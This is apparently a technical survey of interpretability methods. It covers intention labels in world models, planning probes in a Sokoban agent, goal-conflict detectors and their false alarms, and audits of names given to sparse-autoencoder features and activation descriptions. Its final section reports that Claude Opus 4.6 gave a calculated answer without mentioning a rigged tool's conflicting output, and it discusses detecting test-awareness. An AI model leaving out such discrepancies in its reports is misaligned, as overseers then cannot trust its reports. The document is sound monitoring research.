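The label "intends to turn left" on the vehicle's screen could refer to the cyclist ahead or to the vehicle. If it refers to the cyclist, it names the model's representation of the cyclist's intention, and editing that representation should change the forecast of where the cyclist will go. If it refers to the vehicle, it names the model's own plan, and editing that plan should change how the vehicle steers.

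*Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* (Alcedo, Lima and Alami, 2025) describes a simulated robot that follows a person through a grid world to an unknown destination. The robot's world model compresses the robot's view into eight unnamed factors, each with eight possible values. To estimate what the person believes, the robot simulates moving to the person's position and uses its own model to predict what it would see from there.

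The robot earned substantially more reward with these estimates than with random ones, so they contain useful information. But an engineer who labelled them "what the person believes" would be mislabelling the robot's estimate of the view from another position. The method assumes that the person senses and moves much as the robot does. The estimates also sometimes included nonexistent goals and misplaced walls, and a reader who trusted the label would attribute these errors to the person.

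### Labels for what other people intend

*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) was an early attempt to make such predictions readable. A theory of mind is a model of what someone else believes and wants. The researchers used 75 recordings of people playing a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Each player had ten minutes to treat as many of the 34 victims in a damaged building as possible.

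Their model has three parts. The first keeps a map of what the player has probably seen. The second, a neural network, predicts the player's intent, which they define as the position the player is heading for. The third uses A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to work out the next action from the map and the intent.

Nobody had recorded what the players really intended, so Oguntola and colleagues reconstructed it from their actions:

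```
p(intent | map, action)  ∝  p(action | map, intent) · p(intent | map)
```

A* supplies the first factor on the right. The second factor weights each victim or door by one divided by its distance. Suppose a player turns left, and a left turn begins the shortest path both to a victim two steps away and to a door four steps away. The weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the victim gets a probability of two thirds and the door one third. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of inference needs an assumption about the planner, and here the assumption is that players plan with A*. If a player turns left because she is lost, the method still assigns her a goal on the left.

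The neural network contains a concept whitening layer, which removes the correlations between the entries of z and then rotates z so that each of ten chosen axes responds to one concept. Four of the concepts are stages of the mission, three describe what the experimenters had told the player, and three describe what is in view. The concepts are meant as reasons for the predicted intent, and none of them is itself an intention.

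The model predicted the next room or victim correctly in 84.0% of cases with the layer and 73.0% without it. Accuracy fell to 69.2% when the layer lacked the three concepts about what players had been told, and to 41.2% when it had only the three about what was in view.

These figures come from players who were not in the training data, so they are evidence that the model can predict what players do, at least within the same mission. There is weaker evidence that it identifies their reasons. Oguntola and colleagues suggest that if the most active concept is "doesn't know what the beep means", an assistant could explain the beep to the player. But the network's input is a map of blocks, with no record of what anyone told the player, so the axis can respond only to the effects of a player's ignorance on the map.

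A simple classifier used the ten concept activations to identify, with 93% accuracy, which type of destination the network had predicted. This result doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. Changing a concept and observing the predicted intent would test that, but Oguntola and colleagues left this test to future work.

### Intention states named by a language model

*Learning Human Habits with Rule-Guided Active Inference* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose latent representation includes intention states. Active inference is a neuroscience theory in which perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. The model predicts people's next actions from recordings of basketball, driving behind another car and an old shooting game, and the next step in synthetic medical interviews.

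At each moment, the model has a list of numbers S for the surroundings and one symbol m for the mental state. Rules connect typical combinations of the two to an action:

```
S near "car ahead very close"  and  m = "cautious"   →   brake
```

If no rule applies, the model plans ahead. When a data set has no suitable labels for m, a language model proposes them. For basketball, Gong and colleagues described the data in a prompt and asked how many states there should be and what each means. They ended up with three states, which they interpret as habitual play, exploration and switching between subgoals.

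Removing m lowered the model's accuracy over the next three actions from 91.3% to 86.5% in basketball and from 77.2% to 70.9% in the shooting game. This is evidence that m is useful, but it would be just as useful if its three states were called 0, 1 and 2.

Another experiment by Gong and colleagues shows that accuracy depends little on the states the language model proposes. When they replaced the proposed basketball states with groups that a standard clustering algorithm found in the data, accuracy fell by only 0.24 percentage points. In the medical interviews, starting from random states lowered accuracy by 1.54 points, the largest loss in these comparisons. They reasonably present the small losses as a sign that the method is robust, but the same results mean that high accuracy is not evidence that the names given to the states are correct.

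They say that a sensitivity analysis verified the interpretations. That analysis varied the number of states and measured accuracy, training time and speed, none of which would change if someone swapped two names. The names even differ between parts of the paper:

| Data | Names in one place | Names in another |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | exploit, explore | conservative, radical |
| Medical interviews | five phases of questioning, such as "confident diagnosis" | severity from 1 to 5 |

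In the medical interviews, the two sets of names describe different people, since a phase of questioning is a state of the doctor and severity is a property of the patient's illness. In the driving data, "explore" includes sudden braking, but a driver who brakes because a child has run into the road is not exploring.

Gong and colleagues also avoid the problem of inferring goals from behaviour. They say they don't try to recover what people prefer, and they treat the futures their model predicts as the ones people prefer. A driver who habitually drifts out of the lane therefore counts as preferring to drift. This simplification is sensible for predicting drivers, but it removes the difference between what people want and what they do, which is most of what the word "intention" adds.

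McDermott's advice about G0034 suggests a way to test the names. A researcher could show people unlabeled clips from each state and ask them to match the clips to the proposed names. If people can't do better than chance, the names don't describe the states. The researcher could also hold m at "explore" in an unfamiliar situation and check whether the model predicts more unusual actions.

### Plans inside an agent

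The label "intent" can be just as loose when it refers to a system's own plans. *Constructing the Umwelt* (Sang, 2025) describes a driving network that predicts "intent tokens", which are lists of numbers, and uses them to produce a path for the next eight seconds. Sang defines intent as an expectation of the future state, but the network is trained only on the error in the path.

When Sang also trained the tokens to match the representation of the scene that actually followed, the average position error rose from 0.39 to 1.03 metres. The tokens that worked best in this small experiment were not required to represent the future scene. Sang concludes that intent should emerge from the task, but one could equally conclude that nobody knows what these tokens represent, and that "intent" describes what the designer hoped they would represent.

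*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) offers much better evidence, because it defines the concepts precisely and tests whether changing them redirects the agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error which moves earn reward, without a separate world model, so it wasn't obvious that it would plan.

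They probed for two concepts on every square:

```
approach direction:  the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square
push direction:      the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square

possible values:     up, down, left, right, never
```

The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers used a linear probe to predict each concept's value for a square from a layer's 32 numbers for that square.

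Plain accuracy is misleading here because most squares have the value "never". If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five values and would give that probe only 0.19. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board. The board is a weak comparison, because working out where a box will go takes more than a weighted sum. Still, the result shows that the network has already done much of that computation.

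Together, the probes' predictions look like a plan, with arrows that mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. The plan also develops over time. The network normally performs three rounds of computation per move. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves in each of 1,000 games, giving it 15 extra rounds, the probes' F1 rose over those rounds.

The researchers interpret the rise in F1 as the plan getting better. But F1 measures agreement with what the agent went on to do, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it. The rise is better evidence that the agent was settling on a plan. There is some sign of improvement in individual games, where the network sometimes seems to drop a blocked route and find a longer one. Routes also seem to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. The researchers interpreted these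 examples by eye, so the examples support the idea of a search but don't show how often it happens.

The interventions are more convincing. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the direction for the desired move to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route, and compared the results with those from adding random directions of similar size.

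| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Edits to the agent's route had the highest success rates, but random directions also worked about three times in ten. The standard deviation for random directions was over 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite often. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The best evidence that the content of the edit matters comes from the box's route in layer 3, where the probe directions succeeded in 80.6% of cases and random ones in 4.1%.

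In a successful intervention, the edit changes the agent's plan but not its goal, and the agent still gets every box onto a target. The label "plans to push this box left" is well supported, since it predicts the agent's behavior in levels the probe wasn't trained on and editing the plan changes what the agent does. These experiments didn't test the separate label "wants the boxes on the targets".

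It is unclear how well the method would work on the delivery vehicle. The Sokoban network has separate numbers for each square, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan, but a street has no such grid. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

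### Two goals in one network

A label for goal conflict requires evidence about goals as well as plans. A well-known small example is a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" earned nearly the same reward, and either goal could explain the network's behaviour.

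In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that when the cheese was not in the corner, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They also found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the cheese's position. Editing these channels only partly redirected the mouse, because the network also stored the cheese's position elsewhere.

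This is good evidence that the network represents the position of the cheese and uses it, but it doesn't show that anything in the network represents a conflict between goals. Suppose that at a fork the cheese adds 2 points to the score for "left" and the corner adds 1.5 to the score for "right". The mouse goes left, and no number in the network represents the conflict. The two goals rarely conflicted during training, so training did little to encourage such a representation.

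An engineer could still compute a conflict label from outside by reading both goals and checking whether they point in different directions. To test the label, the engineer could move the cheese into the corner. Both goals would remain but no longer conflict, so the label should switch off. If it stays on, it probably indicates that two goals are present, or only that cheese is present.

In a maze, the researcher knows when the goals conflict because they placed the cheese. For a vehicle in traffic, or a language model that has to follow instructions and avoid harm, people would have to judge whether the goals conflict in each case. They would disagree about some cases, and a detector trained on their judgements would also learn their mistakes.

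### Rare conflicts and false alarms

Even with perfect judgements to learn from, a good detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that real goal conflict occurs in 1% of states. A detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it catches 95% of the conflicts, and a specificity of 95%, so it stays silent in 95% of the other states. In 10,000 states:

```
conflicts:      100      alarms:  0.95 ·   100 =  95
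no conflict:  9,900      alarms:  0.05 · 9,900 = 495

share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 495) = 16%
```

The errors come from the much larger number of states without a conflict. The same detector does better or worse depending only on how common conflicts are:

| States with a real conflict | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

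The first row gives the results of testing a detector on equal numbers of examples with and without a conflict. Researchers may then report that 95% of its alarms are correct, but most of its alarms will be false when it is used in the vehicle. If the vehicle checks for conflicts once a second and 1% of checks involve one, an hour of driving produces about 34 correct alarms and 178 false ones.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. An alarm raises the probability of a conflict from 1% to 16%, which may well justify slowing down a little but not an emergency stop. With the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.0% for half of the alarms to be right, and about 99.9% for nine in ten. Measuring a specificity that high takes thousands of states that people have confirmed to be free of conflict.

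If a second, equally accurate detector made mistakes independently of the first, and an alarm required both to agree, 78% of alarms would be right, but the pair would miss about 10% of conflicts instead of 5%. Two probes trained on the same z and the same human labels are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If both react to any cyclist near a parking bay, requiring them to agree will remove few false alarms. The same calculation applies to other rare labels, such as one for whether a language model has recognised that it is being tested.

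## Audits of machine-written names for language model features

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started with a concept, such as "pedestrian" or "push this box left", and looked for it inside a model. A sparse autoencoder instead starts by splitting a model's activations into thousands or millions of unnamed parts, called features, which have to be named afterwards, like the eight video symbols that Liu left unnamed. For language models, another language model usually generates the names.

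### How a feature gets its name

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers z for each token. A single entry of z often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than z has entries, and therefore stores each concept as a direction that runs across many entries. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It learns a dictionary of m directions, d1 to dm, and approximates z by adding them up, each multiplied by a strength f that is never negative:

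```
training minimises   ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ·( f1 + f2 + ... + fm )

where                ẑ = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + ... + fm·dm + b
```

The first term penalises a poor copy of z. The second penalises feature strength, weighted by λ, so the autoencoder uses a few features for each token and leaves the rest at zero. The constant b is the same for every token. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the method assumes a good copy made from few features will consist of the model's own concepts.

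McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, says that models usually have between 100,000 and 10 million features. Naming 10 million features at one minute each would take one person about 80 working years, so researchers automate it.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a recent version of the procedure. A program finds the places where a feature is strongest, cuts out 32 tokens of text around each one, and marks the active tokens with their strengths, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10. A language model reads these excerpts and writes one short description of what they have in common.

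To score the name, researchers give a language model the name and some new text, and ask it to predict where the feature will be active. In the original version, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge predicts a strength for every token. Cheaper versions ask only for a yes or no, either about a whole text or about whether somebody has marked the right tokens in it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the yes-or-no score as

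```
score = correct predictions / all predictions
```

### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a feature fires only on the word "coffee", and three candidate names for it are "coffee", "hot drinks" and "words beginning with coff". Of every 10,000 texts, say 10 mention coffee, 20 mention only other hot drinks, and 1 contains a word like "coffin". The test uses 50 texts in which the feature fires and 50 negative examples in which it doesn't, and the judge applies each name without mistakes. The negative examples can be random texts or a chosen set of 25 texts about tea and 25 about coffins.

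| Name | Score with random negatives | Score with chosen negatives |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 100% | 100% |
| hot drinks | 99.9% | 75% |
| words beginning with "coff" | over 99.9% | 75% |

Fifty random texts include one about tea only about one time in ten, so the wrong names nearly always score as well as the right one. In ordinary use, someone who trusts the name "hot drinks" will expect the feature to fire in 30 of the 10,000 texts, but it will fire in only 10. This error doesn't show up in the test because half of the test's texts are positive, just as the conflict detector's false alarms didn't show up in a balanced test.

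Suppose the feature really fires on every word beginning with "coff". About 45 of its 50 positive examples will still mention coffee, so the name "coffee" scores about 95%. If the tester uses only the strongest examples and they all mention coffee, the name scores 100%. This is a reason to include weaker examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports scores on random fragments of text, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, draw examples from the whole range of strengths at which a feature fires.

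A feature with the name "coffee" and a high score can therefore have any of these faults:

| Fault of the name | What the feature does |
|---|---|
| too broad | stays off in many texts about coffee |
| too narrow | also fires on "coffin" |
| wrong about the effect | fires on coffee, but makes the model write about something else |
| not unique | fires on coffee, as do a dozen other features |

### Coffins, morsels and missing cases

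Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, manually checked names that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The features came from public autoencoders, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

Some of the names held up well. A feature with the name "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of cocktails. Other names were much less accurate:

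| Name (shortened) | What the feature fires on |
|---|---|
| references to coffee | "coff", including in "coffin" |
| the word "Morocco" and related concepts | "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "exposure", including in photography |
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" by itself |
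| discussions of climate change | 96.67% of all tokens |

The names for coffee, Morocco and exposure are too narrow. The name for drinks is too narrow because it leaves out the poison, and too broad because it covers coffee on its own. For the "coffin" feature, at least, the name was wrong but the feature's effect matched what it responds to. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and had the model complete a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

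Ronge and colleagues selected these cases, so the cases can't show how common such errors are. The researchers argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use the names for safety.

Cases in which a feature fails to fire are harder to find, because the language model that writes the name is given only texts that activate the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these cases without using names. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and prompted it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

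One audit sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and 2,061 were suitable for the test. Of these, 1,347 had a naming score of at least 0.9. Most of those were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts with a feature's original examples, without telling them where each text came from. People rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. This is strong evidence that the features miss cases for no reason that a person can see. Rewording the name won't fix that, because people can't find a difference to describe.

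The penalty on feature strength can cause such gaps. Suppose that the activation for a text about algebra is the sum of a "mathematics" direction and an "algebra" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Two separate features would represent it with a total penalty of 2λ. One feature that points along the sum needs a strength of only 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors learning the combined feature, and the "mathematics" feature stays off when the text is about algebra. Tian and colleagues describe this effect, called feature absorption, as a known cause of low sensitivity. They also found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, so adding features to get more precise names can make the gaps worse.

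The 6% figure may be too low for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues counted a feature as suitable only if it fired fairly often and kept firing when they shortened its examples, which excludes features that fire rarely or need a long context.

### One name for many features

McCann examined whether a name identifies a single feature, using 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a very small research model. Researchers, not a language model, had written the labels. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with another feature. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 features.

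Picking out one feature from 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85, which is equivalent to guessing among about seven features. If an engineer reads that a model uses "a plural-noun feature" and switches off one of the 101 features with that description, the behaviour may well continue because of the other 100.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for a dictionary as a whole. Many of the features came from work on closely related grammatical topics, so they were likely to have similar labels. Knowing each feature's layer also helps to tell them apart, but the 101 plural-noun features came from only 18 layers, an average of between five and six per layer.

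McCann expects features to share machine-written names even more often than human labels, but didn't test this. The Llama audit suggests otherwise, at least for exact matches. Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features with "coffee" in the name, and only three had identical names. The human labels averaged about three words, and longer machine-written names leave more room for variation.

However, features with different names don't necessarily behave differently, so counting identical names would miss most of the confusion. One layer had five coffee features, with names such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each name and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. The three features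 with identical names, by contrast, differed both in what activated them and in how they changed the model's output.

The usual score can't reveal any of this, because it tests one feature at a time. McCann proves the simplest case, that two features with the same name must get the same score if they fire on the same test texts. He proposes comparing a feature with its closest neighbours. The judge sees one text in which only the feature fires and another in which only a neighbour fires, and must choose which fits the name better. A result of 50% means that the name doesn't distinguish the two features. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as many judgements as an ordinary score. McCann hasn't run this test, so it is unclear how many current names would pass.

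### Good names for untrained networks

Names can also score well when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B name them and score the names. For the largest model, scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model, but for the smallest, the random copies scored lower.

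Even a random network receives the same vector each time the token "coffee" occurs, and much of that consistency survives the random calculations that follow. A feature can therefore fire on "coffee" and be correctly named for it, so the encoding claim described in earlier sections is true of the random network. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell to about chance.

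In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few. The score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues' result rules out using a high average score as evidence of concepts that the model learned, but because the features differed, they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

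Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They assigned random values to either the feature directions or the patterns that make features fire, kept those values fixed, and trained the rest on Gemma 2 2B. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on naming, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on causal edits, against 0.72. In one baseline, though, the directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. At that limit, a vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, so training could still change the directions substantially.

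Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the correct directions are known. They generated activations from 3,200 directions and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. In the more realistic of two settings, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the directions and the best found 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most frequent directions, which suggests that a feature for something rare, such as a goal conflict, would be hard to find.

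Scores that use human labels may be more demanding. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features of image models with concepts that people have marked in the images. These scores dropped sharply for untrained autoencoders and random activations, and one score fell almost to zero. However, people must first list and mark the concepts, which is the work that automated naming was meant to avoid.

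A feature can also be an accident of one training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each was removed. In the most affected models, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They traced this to a single dominant direction in the activations, which each autoencoder reconstructs from different features. When they removed this direction before training, 73–99.5% of the top features recurred. Without this correction, the highest-ranked features may be the least worth naming.

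### Bad names or bad features

When a name scores badly, either the language model that wrote it missed the feature's pattern or the feature had none. Kim and colleagues built a tool for telling these cases apart and applied it to 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each named every feature. Three interpretability researchers then inspected features in sessions of about two hours, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgements to the features that researcher hadn't seen.

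| Diagnosis | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names fit | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Names miss a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| No coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Concept split arbitrarily between features | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On this evidence, most failures come from the autoencoder. Using a better language model to name the features would help with at most a tenth of them.

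The percentages are rough, because each researcher gave a final diagnosis by hand to only about 90 to 110 features. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. The researchers' judgements had an average F1 of 0.60–0.65 across the categories, and the classifier's had 0.23–0.29. But the hand-made diagnoses are broadly consistent with the percentages. The three researchers gave a total of 61 verdicts of "no coherent pattern" and 20 of "names miss a pattern", though the tool had chosen the features for inspection, so the features aren't a random sample.

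People found failures that the scores did not reveal. A rule based only on the scores classified 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained. One researcher also found that a feature for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", excluded "state", which had its own feature. Each name looked fine until the researcher compared the two features.

"No coherent pattern" means that the researchers saw no such pattern in the texts that activate the feature. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this category may include features with several meanings and features that can be understood only by their effect on what the model writes.

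### What a feature makes the model write

A naming score tests what activates a feature. It doesn't measure the feature's effect on the model's output, so it can't support a claim about how the model uses the feature. Ronge and colleagues found a Llama feature named "mentions of tennis and related terms" and had the model continue "My favorite sport is". The unaltered model wrote about baseball. It wrote about soccer when they strengthened the feature a little, and about tennis only when they doubled that change.

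Output-based naming uses a feature's effect on the model's output to help name it. The last step of a language model compares its final activation with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the tokens that match best become the most likely to come next. Researchers can make the same comparison with a feature's direction d to list the tokens that the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) added such lists to the evidence that a language model uses to write the name.

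Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do without the language model. They read two lists directly from the weights, where e stands for the weights that decide when the feature fires:

```
tokens that switch the feature on:   e · (input vector of each token)
tokens that the feature promotes:    d · (output vector of each token)
```

One feature of Gemma 2 9B promotes tokens including "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". Liu and Deng tested such lists of promoted tokens by setting a feature to zero in a text that strongly activates it and measuring the change in the score of the list's top token. They tested 100 features in each of several layers of Gemma and Llama. In 88–100% of cases, the change was larger than for a comparison feature of similar size that was active at the same place but had no coherent list. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 points,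 depending on the layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

This corrects names that misdescribe a feature's effect, but only for some features. On average, about a quarter of the features in a Gemma layer had a coherent list of promoted tokens, by a cut-off that Liu and Deng chose. Other features may act by changing which earlier words the model attends to, which a list of tokens would not show. Many features could also promote the same words, so the lists don't make names unique.

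Which list is more useful also depends on the layer. In Llama, coherent input lists were common in the early layers and had almost disappeared after the first third of the model, while coherent output lists became more common with depth. The "coffin" feature is in layer 29 of 32, so its output list is more likely to be useful. If "coff" were at the top of that list, an engineer would have a good reason to doubt the name "references to coffee".

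### Better tests and better names

Some critics assume that people treat the names as findings. Ronge and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic, who did much of the early work on these features, have described automated names as only hypotheses about what a feature might correspond to. The Anthropic researchers then test a name by strengthening or weakening the feature and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Their description is fair, but the four faults remain until someone runs the test, and nobody can do that by hand for a million features.

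For some purposes, a feature's name only needs to suggest a hypothesis. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature named "mentions being surprised or shocked" that predicted how much readers engaged with news. A researcher can test whether such mentions predict engagement by counting them in the articles, regardless of what the feature does inside the language model. An engineer who wants to use a feature as an alarm needs to check the feature itself, because the alarm's reliability depends on it.

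Harder negative examples help correct names that are too broad. McCann describes a method by Ma and colleagues that tests a name on texts similar in meaning to the positive examples. Texts like these lowered the score for "hot drinks" to 75% in the coffee example. They do little to correct names that are too narrow, because the texts such a name leaves out are ones on which the feature fires. The tester has to look for those texts among the positive examples, including those on which the feature fires only weakly.

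Another way to catch a name that is too broad is to write new texts based on it and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) applies this test to names from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with their names. Texts based on the name "web development instructions" didn't activate the feature at all. A language model trained to explain features identified the subject as the programming language Dart, and texts about Dart activated the feature strongly. In another case, the model replaced the name "third-person singular verbs" with one about the word "Hates" in film titles. Both examples are selected successes. The test also can't show that a name is too narrow, because texts about Dart would activate the feature just as well if every other programming language activated it too.

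Verbalizers don't need example texts once they are trained. Some describe a model's whole activation in sentences, but the one in *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names one feature at a time. The researchers add the feature's direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to write the feature's existing name. After they trained their largest model on 48,000 names, its names for new features agreed with the existing ones in 52–81% of cases, depending on how they selected the features. Without training, its names agreed in 1–3% of cases.

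A name from the verbalizer can match the existing name and still be wrong, because the existing names came from example texts. Meng and colleagues filtered out the less reliable ones but warn that the verbalizer may still have inherited their errors. The verbalizer did correct some names that were too broad. One feature was named "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest token was always "forever", and the verbalizer named it "forever". Meng and colleagues didn't test whether the verbalizer's names predict a feature's effect. The names can also fail to distinguish features. The verbalizer described two features as "lessons learned" and "lessons", although their directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.09.

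## Audits of sentences written from activations, including released models

Each name in the last section describes one feature. An auditor who wants to know why a language model gave a certain answer needs to understand the whole activation, which would mean combining many names, some of them wrong. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a few sentences about the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic presented a method for describing a language model's activations in sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). They had used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released that model. Nobody knows what Opus 4.6's activations really contain, so the researchers had no correct descriptions to compare theirs with. They trained the system to write descriptions from which another network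 could rebuild the activation.

### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target copy stays frozen, reads ordinary text and supplies an activation h from a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and produces an estimate of h:

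```
z = V(h)        text from the verbalizer
ĥ = R(z)        activation rebuilt from the text

training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
```

The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. Their reconstruction score is 0 for a system that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy:

```
score = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²
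```

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and h as the target. The verbalizer samples words, so the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through it in the usual way. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, which makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the score rose while the text became gibberish. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from h, and the reconstructor to produce h from the summaries. This gave a score of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer close to its earlier wording. The readable style therefore comes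 from Claude's summaries, which the researchers acknowledge also introduce unknown biases.

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains why good reconstruction counted as a sign of a good description. People can't mark a description right or wrong if they don't know what the activation h encodes. But if a network can rebuild h from the text alone, the text must contain information about h. The text is too short to copy a long prompt, so the verbalizer has to select what to include.

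Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested directly whether descriptions revealed facts one would expect an activation to contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training, though some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's text referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers counted references to languages in five such transcripts. References to the language the model later switched to appeared throughout, while other foreign languages hardly came up. The researchers suspected that the training data included prompts translated into English without their answers, and they later found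 such data. This is probably the audit's best-supported finding, since anyone with access to the data can check it without the verbalizer.

In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An auditor who only searched the descriptions for "deception" could have reached a more alarming conclusion.

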